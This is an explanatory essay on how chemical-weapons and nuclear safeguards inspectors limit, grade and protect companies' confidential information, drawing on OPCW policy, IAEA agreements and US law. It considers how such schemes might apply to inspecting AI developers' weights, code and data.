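# How chemical and nuclear inspectors grade business secrets, and which schemes fit AI weights, code and data

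## Chemical and nuclear inspections, and the secrets at stake

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) and the nuclear safeguards agreements let international inspectors into working commercial plants. The Convention, which States began signing in January 1993 and which took effect in April 1997, bans chemical weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, carries out its inspections. Under a safeguards agreement, a State promises to keep its civil nuclear material out of weapons, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in Vienna, checks that it does. Many of the inspected plants make dyes, pesticides or reactor fuel for competitive markets. An inspector with enough access to tell whether such a plant is making a nerve agent or losing uranium can also learn a good deal about how the firm runs it.

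Anyone who wants to send inspectors to AI companies would meet the same difficulty, with secrets that are easier to copy.

### What a chemical firm declares

The Convention sorts chemicals of concern into three lists, called schedules, according to the danger each chemical poses and the amount of legitimate trade in it. In the treaty text published by the OPCW, Schedule 1 covers agents such as sarin, VX and sulfur mustard, which have little or no peaceful use. A country may hold no more than one tonne of them in total at any time, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk but that industry does not make in large commercial quantities, such as thiodiglycol, which is used to make some inks and mustard gas. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry may make in bulk, such as phosgene and hydrogen cyanide. A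 fourth category covers plants that make large amounts of other organic chemicals, with a lower threshold if the product contains phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, which are common in nerve and blister agents.

Outside Schedule 1, which has its own stricter regime, the duties of a plant site depend on its yearly tonnage:

| Category | Site must declare above | Inspectors may come above | Minimum notice | Longest visit without agreed extension |
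|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2 | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| Other organic chemicals | 200 tonnes in all, or 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |

A Schedule 2 declaration gives each plant's main activities, its production capacity, and whether it is dedicated to the declared chemical or makes several products. For each chemical, it gives the year's totals produced, processed, consumed, imported and exported, the amounts expected next year, and the purpose, including the type of final product where possible. If a site has only one such plant, dividing output by capacity gives the utilisation rate, which most firms would rather keep from a rival. Declarations for Schedule 3 chemicals give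 only a band, such as 200 to 1,000 tonnes or 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes.

The State, not the firm, sends this information to the OPCW in The Hague. Every State that joins the Convention must designate a National Authority, an office that deals with the OPCW and with other States. In Britain, the declarations draw on information from industry, universities and government bodies, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. Each year, declarations of past activities are due within 90 days of the year's end, and declarations of planned activities involving Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals are due at least 60 days before the new year begins. The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) reports the status of declarations on past activities as at 31 March 2026.

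### Through a chemical plant

A hypothetical plant uses 15 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year to make printing ink. That is above the inspection threshold, so the OPCW gives notice and sends a team. The inspectors must establish that the site is not making or hiding any Schedule 1 chemical, that the quantities match the declaration, and that nobody is diverting the thiodiglycol to a banned use. A site receives at most two of these routine visits a year, on dates the OPCW picks so that the firm cannot predict them.

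After the first inspection of a Schedule 2 site, the OPCW and the State normally conclude a facility agreement based on a standard model. It sets in advance how often inspectors come, which areas they enter, how they take samples, which records they see and which confidential documents stay on the premises. Schedule 3 sites have no such agreement unless the State asks for one.

*Chemical Industry Inspections*, a training manual from India's National Authority for the CWC, describes an inspection from the side of the officials who escort the inspectors. The inspection begins with a briefing of up to three hours on the site and its rules on safety, access and confidentiality. The escorts must clear up whatever puzzles the inspectors while protecting the firm's confidential information, and these duties can conflict, for example when an inspector asks about an unlabelled tank. The inspectors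 then follow the chemical through the plant. They look at the store where the feedstock arrives, the pipes, valves and flow meters that lead to the reactors, the outside of the reaction vessels, the control equipment, the waste area, and the storage for batches that failed specification. They also read records and take samples to check for undeclared scheduled chemicals. The team completes its preliminary report within 24 hours of finishing the inspection, and an escort countersigns it.

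An inspector checking an ink factory for chemical weapons activity could also learn many of the firm's business secrets. She could read the suppliers' names off the drums, work out the proportions of the mixture from the flow meters, and note temperatures and reaction times from a control screen. The pile of failed batches would give her a reject rate. If her instrument lists everything in a sample, she may find the additive that the firm never patented because a patent would have published it. Sales records that prove where the thiodiglycol went could also reveal the firm's customers. The Convention's list of areas to inspect mentions only the "external aspect" of the reaction vessels, but this protects the firm less than it might seem to, because so much of a recipe can be worked out from the outside.

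### What a State owes the nuclear inspectors

Nuclear inspectors mostly count nuclear material. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, every member State without nuclear weapons must conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA, based on a model text called INFCIRC/153. According to the IAEA's *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016), the State accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities, and the IAEA has the right and duty to verify that none of it goes into nuclear explosives.

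The basic tool is material accounting, which works much like a stocktake in a warehouse. Rosenthal, Fishbone and colleagues (2019), in *Deterring Nuclear Proliferation*, a textbook from Brookhaven National Laboratory, quote the model text's requirement that the IAEA report, for each material balance area, how much material is unaccounted for over a given period and how accurate that figure is. A material balance area is a zone, often a plant or part of one, where operators measure everything that enters and leaves. The sum is simple:

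*material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments and measured losses − closing stock*

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 tonnes of uranium, receives 400, ships 390 and discards 2 as measured waste. The books show 108 tonnes. If the physical stocktake finds 107.95, 50 kilograms are unaccounted for. The difference could be theft or ordinary error in the scales and assays. Judging which is more likely depends on how accurate the measurements are, so the model text calls for limits of accuracy beside the amount. Seals and cameras monitor the material between measurements. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, IAEA officials chose their targets to catch a diversion before a State could build even one weapon, and aimed for a 90–95% chance of detection for the most sensitive material.

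The nuclear system has intermediaries like those in the chemical one. Plant operators report through an accounting system that their State keeps, and a Facility Attachment serves the same purpose as the chemical system's facility agreement. The State and the IAEA negotiate an attachment for each plant, using design information the State has supplied. The attachment records which inspections take place, where, when and with which instruments.

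Accounting can catch the diversion of declared material but is much weaker at detecting undeclared facilities. After the discovery of Iraq's secret weapon programme, States negotiated a supplement, the model Additional Protocol (INFCIRC/540). A State that adopts an Additional Protocol gives the IAEA broader access to information and locations. It reports on mines, fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material, plans for nuclear development, and exports and imports of specified equipment. This creates a different risk for firms with secrets, since research and future plans can be worth more to a rival than last year's inventory.

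### Through a fuel plant

A second inspector visits a factory that makes fuel for light-water reactors, the most common kind of power reactor. Uranium hexafluoride arrives in steel cylinders from an enrichment plant. She checks their weight, takes a gamma-ray reading of the enrichment (the share of the fissile isotope uranium-235), and has the laboratory analyse samples from a smaller number of cylinders. The factory turns the contents into oxide powder, presses the powder into pellets, bakes them, loads them into metal tubes and bundles the tubes into fuel assemblies, many of which contain hundreds of tubes and thousands of pellets. As Rosenthal and colleagues explain, the form of the uranium affects how she can measure it. Pellets are fairly easy to measure but very numerous, while in a finished assembly the outer tubes shield the inner ones from her detector. She also has to measure the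 scrap and waste, which are significant, or her uranium accounts will not balance.

The secrets that the inspector at the fuel factory could learn by accident are therefore hard to separate from the information she needs. Comparing the quantity of scrap with the quantity of fuel shipped gives the factory's yield. The enrichments of the finished assemblies hint at the fuel design a particular customer ordered, and the shipping records amount to an order book. The IAEA needs the scrap figure, even though a competitor would pay for it. The inspector at the ink plant has less of this problem, because she can satisfy herself that there is no sarin on the site without learning the recipe for the ink.

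The secrets are more sensitive one step earlier in the fuel cycle, at enrichment plants. These plants use gas centrifuges, which spin so fast that they must be made from light, strong materials to extremely fine tolerances. Working out how to connect thousands of them can take years of research. Rosenthal and colleagues describe the designs as both commercially sensitive and dangerous to spread. A. Q. Khan stole centrifuge technology from the company URENCO in the Netherlands in 1974. It became the basis of Pakistan's weapon programme, and Khan later sold it through a clandestine network. He was an insider, not an inspector, but the case explains why plant owners restrict access to the centrifuge halls and disagree about which measurements they can accept.

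### Confidential business information and the fears of industry

Confidential business information is technical or commercial information whose disclosure would harm the firm that owns it or give a rival an advantage. Ink recipes, reject rates, customer lists, scrap figures and centrifuge drawings all qualify. Under the Convention's Confidentiality Annex, however, information counts as confidential if the State it concerns designates it so, or if the OPCW's Director-General judges that its disclosure could damage that State or the working of the treaty. The test does not mention companies, so a firm that wants protection has to persuade its own government to claim it. If the government does not, protection depends on the Director-General's judgement.

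In *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, Ettore Greco (1991) noted the same absence in the draft treaty and reported a wide belief that the treaty could put confidential information at greater risk than any earlier arms control agreement. Part of the worry comes from the chemistry. IAEA inspectors track three elements (uranium, plutonium and thorium), whose radioactivity makes them easier to detect. But chemical inspectors must look for a very large number of substances with a wide range of equipment, which also picks up other things.

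After the use of chemical weapons in the Iran–Iraq war and the thaw between Washington and Moscow revived the negotiations, the big Western chemical associations declared support in principle for a treaty and insisted in return on protection for business information. Their representatives met the negotiators regularly in Geneva, and in June 1991 the major associations submitted joint proposals on how to verify that industry was not making weapons. They liked plant-by-plant agreements best because these could take account of the particular features of each site. Greco thought them too costly, and Sweden proposed moving away from them while opening more plants to routine inspection. The Swedish paper also pointed out that without such agreements the inspectorate would not need to keep detailed files on each plant, which firms might have found uncomfortable. The final text is a compromise, with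 agreements the norm for Schedule 2 sites and made only on request for Schedule 3 sites.

CEFIC, the European industry federation, also wanted a proposed additional type of inspection to check only for Schedule 1 chemicals. Most Western governments thought that too narrow to be effective. Under the treaty as adopted, inspectors visit Schedule 3 plants and compare activities with the declarations, but their one "particular aim" there is to verify that Schedule 1 chemicals are absent, and they see records only where both sides agree that it would help. This looks like a compromise in which industry did fairly well, though cost was also pushing governments toward narrower inspections.

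The negotiators also had some practical evidence from national trial inspections, which governments ran at civilian plants and military bases before the treaty existed. Governments reported the results to the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva forum where the talks took place. Several of these reports, which Greco drew on, concluded that secrecy questions are resolved quickly when inspectors, officials and plant staff cooperate, and stall when they do not. Britain ran four trials at military sites using random, selective access, an early form of what the treaty calls managed access. It concluded that inspectors could do their work without learning secrets they should not, even at places that store nuclear weapons. I would give this evidence some weight, but not a lot.

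The trials are decent evidence that the procedures can be carried out, but weaker evidence that secrets would stay safe in a real inspection. A State rehearsing on its own sites had every reason to cooperate, and no foreign competitor stood to gain from what the mock inspectors saw.

### The secrets of an AI developer

An AI developer's confidential business information differs in form from a chemical firm's. Most of it is digital, and a few items account for most of its value.

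Model weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them or more, that are adjusted during training until an AI model performs well. The finished set is a file. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model. Someone who copies the weights has the finished product, whereas someone who stole the ink recipe would still have to build a plant, buy feedstock and learn to run the process.

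Training code and methods are the software, settings and know-how used to turn data and computing power into a model. They include the program that runs the training, the model's design, the order of the training stages, and many small discoveries about what works and what wastes money. They are the closest thing in AI to a process recipe. Some of this information is stored in files, but an experienced engineer could learn and remember other parts from one conversation or a look at a screen.

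Training data are the text, images and other records a model learns from, and the proportions in which the developer mixes them. The proportions can be as valuable as the records, because a rival may be able to collect much of the same public text but not know how much of each kind to use. The data may also include personal records or licensed material, so a leak could harm people who have no connection with the developer.

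No treaty provides for inspections of AI weights, code or data, and no international body has a mandate like the OPCW's or the IAEA's to enter an AI developer's premises. Arguments about how well the chemical and nuclear rules would work there therefore have to rest on published proposals and prototypes.

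## Which information inspectors may ask for

An inspector at the ink plant may ask for the sales records even though they would also reveal the firm's customers. Under the relevance test, inspectors may ask for information only if they need it to judge whether the site complies with the treaty. This test comes before any grading of sensitivity and does not depend on the harm a disclosure could do. Inspectors should not collect irrelevant information, however harmless, and no one may use the value of relevant information as a reason to hide a violation.

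### How information relates to the treaty

The test is in the Policy on Confidentiality, which contains the OPCW's rules for classifying, handling and releasing confidential information. The Convention's member States adopted the policy in 1997, and the version they approved in November 2017 sorts information into three kinds by its relation to the Convention (OPCW, 2017). The examples here come from the hypothetical ink plant.

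| Relation to the Convention | Example | What inspectors do |
|---|---|---|
| Pertinent: the OPCW needs it to do its work, or the State must provide it | Tonnes of thiodiglycol used in the year | Ask for it, check it and report on it |
| Unrelated, but the State shows it to demonstrate compliance or reveals it by accident | A pigment supplier's name on a drum | Normally make no record and pass it to nobody |
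| Unrelated, and the State denies access | Formulas for inks that contain no thiodiglycol | Respect the refusal, provided the State still meets its obligations |

A firm may have good reason to show inspectors something unrelated to chemical weapons. If a locked room worries them, the quickest way to settle the matter may be to open it and show them that it holds only pigment mills. The inspectors then learn which mills the firm uses.

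Inspectors also learn things that nobody decided to show them. The policy's definition of information covers documents, data, samples, dust caught in filters, and anything a person picks up through the senses. The drafters warned that clothes and personal belongings could also become sources of information. An inspector who recognises a solvent by its smell has acquired information, even if she writes nothing down. Much of what a team learns on a site visit probably comes to it this way.

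An item's relevance to the treaty can change during an inspection. A reactor's temperature log is irrelevant while everything suggests that the reactor makes ink. If the waste contains a compound that the ink process should not produce, the log may help to explain it and becomes relevant. The policy leaves such judgements to the people on site because they depend so heavily on context. That flexibility is sensible, but it means that a firm cannot mark each of its files beforehand as permanently relevant or irrelevant.

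Relevance also depends on the inspectors' task. A shipping record is relevant when they check a Schedule 2 site for diversion, but it may not be at a Schedule 3 site, where their aim is narrower.

### Asking for the minimum

Article VIII, paragraph 5 of the Convention requires the OPCW to carry out its inspections in the least intrusive way that still achieves their objectives in good time. The OPCW may request "only information and data necessary to fulfil its responsibilities", and it must take every precaution to protect what it learns. Its *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* (the Confidentiality Annex) requires the organisation's agreements and regulations to specify as precisely as possible what a State has to make available. Inspectors may request only what their mandate requires, may not record unrelated information they come across, and may include only facts relevant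 to compliance in their reports.

Inspectors may ask only for the minimum information their job requires, so a harder job justifies asking for more, and there is no fixed limit on the amount. An inspector who can establish with one sample that sarin is absent has no grounds to request a year of production logs, but she may have grounds if the result is ambiguous.

The nuclear version is in paragraph 8 of INFCIRC/153, the model text that the IAEA published as *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972). The IAEA may require only the minimum information consistent with its responsibilities. For facilities, this means the minimum it needs to safeguard the nuclear material inside them. (The same paragraph lets a State keep its most sensitive designs on its own premises for the IAEA to examine there.)

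Because nuclear inspectors mostly count material, the drafters could be more specific than their chemical counterparts. Paragraph 43 lists the design information that a State must hand over, including the plant's purpose, nominal capacity and location, the form and flow of the nuclear material, and the general layout of the important equipment that handles it. The State must also describe the features and procedures that matter for accounting, containment (the walls, containers and seals that keep material in place) and surveillance. At the fuel factory, the IAEA would learn where powder becomes pellets and where the scrap goes. The list does not mention the firm's costs or the settings that determine the quality of its pellets.

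Paragraph 46 goes on to limit what the IAEA does with the design information once it has it. It gives six uses:

- to identify the features of the plant and its material that matter for safeguards, in enough detail to make verification easier;
- to draw the material balance areas and choose the points where inspectors measure flows and stocks, with a special area around a commercially sensitive step if the State asks for one;
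- to set the usual timing and procedures for physical stocktakes;
- to decide which records and reports the IAEA needs and how it will evaluate them;
- to set requirements and procedures for verifying the quantity and location of the material;
- to choose the methods of containment and surveillance and the points where inspectors apply them.

Paragraph 46 does not contain the word "only", but its list has no catch-all at the end, and paragraph 47 allows the IAEA to re-examine designs only with a view to changing what it did under paragraph 46, so it is reasonable to read the list as closed. On that reading, an IAEA official may use the fuel factory's layout to decide where a camera should go, but not to compare its efficiency with that of a factory in another country, even though she already has the drawing and needs no further information from the State.

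A limit on use protects the firm when information is both necessary and valuable, because the minimum rule doesn't stop inspectors from asking for it. The chemical treaty has a looser limit. Article VII, paragraph 6 requires each State to use information it receives in confidence from the OPCW exclusively in connection with its rights and obligations under the Convention, which leaves more room for argument than six listed uses. Both limits are hard to enforce, though, because nobody can see which comparisons an official makes in her head.

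### Protected subjects in American law

Treaties bind States, so a firm that wants to know what it must show an inspector will usually look to its own country's law. The U.S. *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* allows an inspection to extend to everything on the premises that is related to compliance, including records, papers, processes, controls, structures and vehicles. It then lists subjects that inspections may not reach "unless required by the Convention". Congress took the same approach for nuclear inspectors in the 2006 law that carries out the American version of the Additional Protocol. The 2006 law's list, now in Title 22 of the U.S. Code, *Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, applies to complementary access, the visits that an Additional Protocol allows in addition to ordinary inspections.

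| Subject | Chemical inspections | Nuclear complementary access |
|---|---|---|
| Financial data | Protected | Protected, except production data |
| Sales and marketing data | Protected, except shipment data | Protected, except shipment data |
| Pricing data | Protected | Protected |
| Personnel data | Protected | Protected |
| Research data | Protected | Protected |
| Patent data | Protected | Protected |
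| Data kept for environmental or workplace safety rules | Protected | Protected |
| People and vehicles at the gate | Protected, with a gap for some departing vehicles | Not listed |

The exceptions in the lists show that Congress considered what is relevant to an inspection. Inspectors may ask for shipment data because they need to know who received a chemical or a consignment of uranium to trace it, though they do not need to know what the customer paid. The same reasoning applies to vehicles. The chemical list protects every vehicle that enters, but the only departing vehicles it protects are personal passenger cars, so it does not cover a lorry that leaves with drums on board.

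Protection for environmental and safety data probably has a different purpose, which is to reassure firms that a treaty inspection will not also be used to find breaches of American pollution law. The chemical Act adds to this reassurance by barring employees of the federal environmental and workplace safety agencies from accompanying the inspectors, although an FBI agent must do so.

The words "unless required by the Convention" mean that inspectors can still ask for listed information when the Convention requires it. The nuclear law has an equivalent exception, which Congress needed for research data. A State with an Additional Protocol has to report certain fuel-cycle research to the IAEA, so an absolute bar on research data could have put American law in conflict with the protocol it was meant to carry out.

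Section 103(g) of the chemical Act defines "United States confidential business information", a list that is easy to confuse with the protected subjects. It includes all the protected subjects and adds chemical structures, plant design, technology and operating methods, commercial sales, shipments and uses of a chemical, and any input or result that identifies the type or quantity of chemicals at a plant. Inspectors come to check the quantity of chemicals at a plant, so this list cannot define what they may not see. It serves other parts of the Act, such as the section that protects firms' information from public records requests.

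The government's implementing rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), defined confidential business information as the classes in both lists, along with other trade secrets. This definition works well for deciding what officials must protect. But a manager who used it to decide what to withhold from inspectors would refuse to tell them how much thiodiglycol the plant used, and the inspection would achieve very little.

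Congress also gave firms a chance to settle questions of relevance in advance. Under the Act, a facility agreement must detail which areas, equipment, computers, records, data and samples are open to inspection and which are closed. The owner may take part in preparing for the negotiations and may observe them as far as practicable. For a firm with one or two secrets that it can name, this is probably more useful than the general list, because the firm knows where its valuable records are and can explain why they have no bearing on the treaty before inspectors arrive.

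American law uses thresholds to exclude some information, so inspectors never have to judge its relevance. No one has to report a substance, or submit to a routine inspection about it, if it contains less than 10% of a Schedule 2 chemical or less than 80% of a Schedule 3 chemical. A threshold is much easier to apply than a judgement about context, but a would-be violator also knows exactly how far to dilute.

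### When the information is a State secret

The United States has nuclear weapons, so the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not oblige it to accept IAEA safeguards, but it has agreed to let inspectors into civil plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses those plants, has rules for cases where an inspector needs information that is a commercial or military secret.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) covers commercial secrets in 10 CFR 75.13, *Communication of information to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)*. As the rule stood in October 2025, the NRC normally passes on the information that plant owners submit for safeguards, but an owner may ask it not to send a particularly sensitive item that the firm customarily holds in confidence. The owner has to identify the document, or the relevant part, and give full reasons. The NRC then weighs the firm's competitive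 position against the US undertaking to cooperate with the IAEA, taking into account the IAEA's own duty to protect industrial secrets. If the NRC agrees, it does not send the item but chooses a place where IAEA inspectors can still read it.

A firm cannot get this treatment merely by asking the NRC to keep a document from the public. That request falls under a separate rule, and granting it does not settle whether the IAEA should receive the document.

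The last paragraph of 75.13 lets the NRC decide, on its own initiative or at a licensee's request, that the IAEA will neither receive nor examine certain information. The decision must be consistent with the safeguards agreements. Without this condition, the NRC could withhold information that the agreements entitle inspectors to see.

Access to classified information is covered by 10 CFR 95.36, the NRC's *Access by representatives of the International Atomic Energy Agency*. As it stood in February 2026, part of the rule requires a plant to show an authorised IAEA representative National Security Information, the ordinary kind of classified information, if it is "relevant" to the visit or inspection. Information is relevant to a visit if the IAEA needs it to verify what the plant has submitted, and relevant to an inspection if the NRC's access rules entitle an inspector to it. The plant must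 record each document it releases and when, and keep the record for five years.

An authorisation under 95.36 never allows a plant to show Restricted Data to the IAEA, however relevant it may be. Restricted Data is the Atomic Energy Act's category for secrets about nuclear weapons, the production of materials such as enriched uranium and plutonium, and the use of those materials to produce energy. According to the U.S. Code, nothing in the 2006 law permits disclosure of Restricted Data or other classified information to the IAEA. The NRC's rule dates from 1997 and does not rely on that law.

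The exclusion is easy to defend for weapon designs, since no inspector of a civil plant needs them. It is harder to defend for enrichment. Details of how a plant enriches uranium can bear directly on whether the plant is enriching more than its owner declared, but they can also be excluded as too sensitive. Inspectors then have to answer that question some other way.

### A notebook in the laboratory

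These rules are harder to apply to a research notebook than to price lists or sarin. Suppose that 12 kilograms of the ink plant's 15 tonnes of thiodiglycol went to a small laboratory on the site. That is less than 0.1 per cent of the year's use. Ordinary error in the plant's flow meters could be larger than that, so the annual totals cannot show what happened to the 12 kilograms. In the laboratory, the inspector sees a chemist's notebook open to a page that mentions thiodiglycol and a product identified only by a code number. The firm tells her that the notebook is about a new ink with a valuable formula and has nothing to do with the Convention.

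An inspector has to judge whether a page is relevant before she has read it, but relevance depends on what the page says. She cannot know beforehand whether it records the synthesis of a Schedule 1 agent, which is relevant, or describes a new ink, which is not.

The duty to ask for the minimum partly solves this problem, because the inspector's mandate concerns 12 kilograms of a declared chemical, not the chemist's ideas. She can ask to see what is left of the chemical, the laboratory's waste records, and a sample of the coded product. If these account for the 12 kilograms, she has no reason to open the notebook. If several kilograms remain unexplained, the notebook entries about experiments with the chemical become pertinent, but the other pages stay as private as before.

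The American list gives a quicker answer. It protects research data, including a chemist's notebook, so the inspectors may not read it. On a routine visit with nothing out of place, this is the right result, and the firm's escort can reach it without arguing about chemistry. In this case, something may be out of place. If the inspectors cannot rule out a banned synthesis or a diversion without the notebook, the Convention arguably requires access despite the protection.

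So relevance still has to be judged under the list, but the inspector has to connect the notebook to a particular treaty duty, and the firm does not have to explain why it wants privacy. This helps honest firms. Without its exception, though, the list would also have let violators hide evidence in the kinds of records it protects.

An IAEA inspector on a routine visit to the fuel factory would have less to argue about. INFCIRC/153 limits her access to the agreed strategic points and to the accounting and operating records that the State must keep, which do not include a research notebook. If the IAEA concludes that its information is inadequate, it can seek a special inspection, which may cover further information and places if the State agrees. The nuclear rules are clearer for the firm, but they leave an inspector's suspicion about a notebook for diplomats to resolve.

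### Hiding behind "not relevant"

Under the Annex, a State may point out equipment, documents or areas that it considers sensitive and unrelated to the inspection. The policy requires inspectors to respect a denial of access that is consistent with the State's rights and obligations. A firm that had made a nerve agent would describe its notebook as sensitive and unrelated, just as a firm that had made a new ink would, and neither text provides for anyone to decide on the spot whether the notebook really is unrelated. An owner with something to hide would therefore seem to have an easy excuse if his government were willing to back him.

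The policy contains a rule against this. Calling information confidential must not undermine a State's obligation to demonstrate compliance, and it "shall not be used by a State Party to conceal non-compliance". Strictly, the rule covers the label "confidential" and not the label "unrelated". This gap does not help a violator much, because the Annex lets a State protect its secrets only if it still demonstrates compliance, whichever label it uses.

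The inspector in the laboratory cannot recognise concealment, so a ban on it would be close to useless if it relied on her catching the owner in bad faith. The rule has practical force because it places the burden on the State. The State has to satisfy her about the 12 kilograms, and she does not have to prove that the notebook describes a banned synthesis. If the State withholds the notebook and offers nothing else, it has not met that burden. Her report must keep to facts relevant to compliance, and an unexplained quantity of a Schedule 2 chemical is surely one of them.

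An honest firm therefore has a strong incentive to find another way to answer. A dishonest one can invent an answer by supplying false waste records and a harmless sample under the right code number. Inspectors bound by the relevance rules cannot catch a good forgery, but they might not have caught it by reading the notebook either, since a chemist who expects inspectors can keep two notebooks.

The nuclear text has a more definite procedure for a standoff. If the State and the IAEA disagree about the need for extra access, the IAEA's Board of Governors or an arbitral tribunal can consider the dispute. If action is essential and urgent, the Board can call on the State to act without waiting for the outcome. If the Board finds that the IAEA is "not able to verify that there has been no diversion", it can report the matter, ultimately to the UN Security Council, without finding that a diversion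 took place. This answers the objection better than a ban on concealment does, because a refusal has consequences even when nobody learns what the State refused to show. However, the procedure is slow and political, and the Board must first give the State every reasonable opportunity to reassure it.

In the United States, a private firm acting alone could not block a chemical inspection for long. The owner may refuse consent "for any reason or no reason", but the government can then ask a judge for a warrant. For a routine inspection, the judge must promptly issue one if the government's affidavit shows that the site and the inspection meet the Act's conditions. A challenge inspection, which another member State requests because it suspects a violation, requires a criminal warrant based on probable cause. Once the Act authorises an inspection, anyone who wilfully obstructs it breaks the law.

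The government has a much stronger power to refuse than the firm does. Under the Act, the President may deny a request to inspect any facility in the United States if he determines that the inspection may threaten national security. The Act describes this power as consistent with the objective of eliminating chemical weapons, but it lacks the Annex's requirement to demonstrate compliance in some other way. If its own law gave it this power, a State that wanted to hide a weapons programme would have little need to argue about whether notebooks were relevant.

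The burden on the State can also harm innocent firms. Suppose that the ink maker cannot account for the last two kilograms because a technician poured them away without writing it down. The firm opens the notebook, which describes an ink. The inspector has now learned a trade secret that turned out to have no bearing on the Convention. She may not record it or pass it on, but she cannot forget it, so the firm's protection depends on how she and the OPCW handle what she knows.

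## The grades of sensitivity

Some of what an inspector learns at the ink plant goes back to The Hague. A rival might be slightly interested in the year's tonnage of thiodiglycol and very interested in the list of customers. Part V of the Policy on Confidentiality therefore sorts confidential information into three grades, according to the harm that disclosure would do. The grade determines how staff must mark, store, copy and send an item.

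The grades are older than the OPCW. In June 1995, almost two years before the Convention took effect, a group chaired by Antony Taubman of Australia merged a classification system it had already agreed on into a single draft policy, according to the OPCW Preparatory Commission's *Expert Group on Confidentiality Eighth Report* (1995).

### Three degrees of harm

The two essential factors in choosing a grade are the damage that disclosure could do to a State, a firm, a person or the treaty, and the selective advantage it could give to someone else. When deciding whether an item is confidential at all, the Director-General weighs these factors along with the needs of verification and the benefits of telling the public how the treaty works. Public interest can therefore keep an item out of the graded system, but it is not an essential factor in choosing a grade.

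The OPCW gives each grade a criterion and a list of examples:

| Grade | What unauthorised disclosure would do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| OPCW RESTRICTED | Be "prejudicial" to the Convention's effectiveness or credibility, or to the interests of a State, a firm, a government body or a citizen | Declarations that the State considers this sensitive; general reports on the results of verification; information due to all member States; routine confidential letters; less sensitive working papers |
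| OPCW PROTECTED | Possibly cause "substantial damage" to any of these | Declarations that the State considers this sensitive; unpublished information about production processes; general information about sales and costs; inspection reports; inspection plans; facility agreements |
| OPCW HIGHLY PROTECTED | Cause "serious damage" to the Convention or its aims, or to the same interests through a loss of national security or commercial secrecy | Declarations that the State considers this sensitive; samples and their analysis; especially sensitive information from a State; details normally needed only during an inspection, such as flow diagrams, site plans, process settings and customer lists |

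The criteria are inconsistent about how likely harm must be. Disclosure of RESTRICTED or HIGHLY PROTECTED information "would" do harm, while disclosure of PROTECTED information "may". Read literally, PROTECTED requires only a chance of substantial damage, but HIGHLY PROTECTED requires an expectation of serious damage. Part V also does not explain the line between substantial and serious damage, so two careful officials could easily disagree about how to grade the ink plant's reject rate.

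The examples are more helpful, because several come in pairs that differ mainly in detail. A note that the plant sells most of its ink to packaging firms is general commercial information, so it would probably be PROTECTED, while a list of those firms with the quantity each one bought would probably be HIGHLY PROTECTED. Similarly, an unpublished outline of how the plant makes ink belongs at PROTECTED, and the temperatures and reaction times belong at HIGHLY PROTECTED.

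Some of the information on the PROTECTED list belongs to the OPCW itself, including its plans for inspections, its goals at a particular site and its inspectors' travel arrangements. A leak of these would harm the treaty but not the ink plant, and might help the plant if it were hiding something. The plant's managers are among the people who must not see them.

Each name begins with "OPCW" because many governments have their own secrecy grades, some with similar names. A clerk who saw only "RESTRICTED" on a folder could apply a country's rules instead of the OPCW's.

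Information below the lowest grade is still not public. The OPCW (2008) told National Authorities that its staff strictly control even the "unclassified" information they receive from member States, and that nobody may release it to the public without the State's consent. A firm deciding whether to classify its information is therefore choosing between kinds of careful handling, and publication is a separate decision with its own procedure.

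### Who chooses the grade

A State decides the grade of the confidential information it provides. The examples in Part V do not limit this power, and the 2008 guidance calls the State's authority over both the grade and the method of delivery "ultimate".

This explains why declarations appear in the examples for all three grades. Suppose two neighbouring countries each have an ink plant that uses 15 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year, and both file the same form. One government marks it RESTRICTED because the plant's size is common knowledge in the trade. The other marks it HIGHLY PROTECTED because the form would reveal the plant's utilisation rate. Both have used the system correctly. Someone who sees only the grade on a declaration learns how sensitive its owner considers it, but little about what it contains.

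Here too, the firm has to go through its government. Under Part V, a manager who thinks a grade is too low has no vote and cannot appeal.

When a State sends the Technical Secretariat, the OPCW's permanent staff, unmarked information that looks confidential, the Director-General or his delegate gives it a provisional grade and must promptly consult the State. The State can confirm, change or remove the grade. Staff members also give a provisional grade to each document they write, and the Director-General or his delegate decides the final grade.

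A document written in The Hague normally takes a grade at least as high as its most sensitive source. It may need a higher one, because facts that have little value separately can be valuable together. For example, an official with one table of the output of twenty ink plants and another of their capacity could see which firms have the spare capacity to undercut their rivals. Nobody who supplied the figures considered that combination when choosing a grade.

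During an inspection, the State's representatives can grade an item on the spot, with immediate effect. They can also settle grades beforehand in the facility agreement. If an inspector learns something sensitive that nobody has graded, she must treat it as HIGHLY PROTECTED unless the State decides otherwise. This is stricter than the rule for an unmarked paper in The Hague, probably because an official there can telephone the State before anyone else reads the paper, while an inspector inside a plant often can't call first.

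Sensitive information unrelated to the treaty also starts at the highest grade if an inspector comes across it by accident. Even general information about the ink plant's costs, which would normally suggest a grade of PROTECTED, should initially be treated by staff as HIGHLY PROTECTED if it is irrelevant to compliance.

Irrelevance raises an item's grade, even though inspectors are supposed to judge relevance separately from sensitivity. The OPCW has no use for irrelevant information, so strict handling barely hinders its work. An inspector trained to recognise nerve agents is also a poor judge of which numbers on a wall matter to an ink maker, and the default means she doesn't have to guess.

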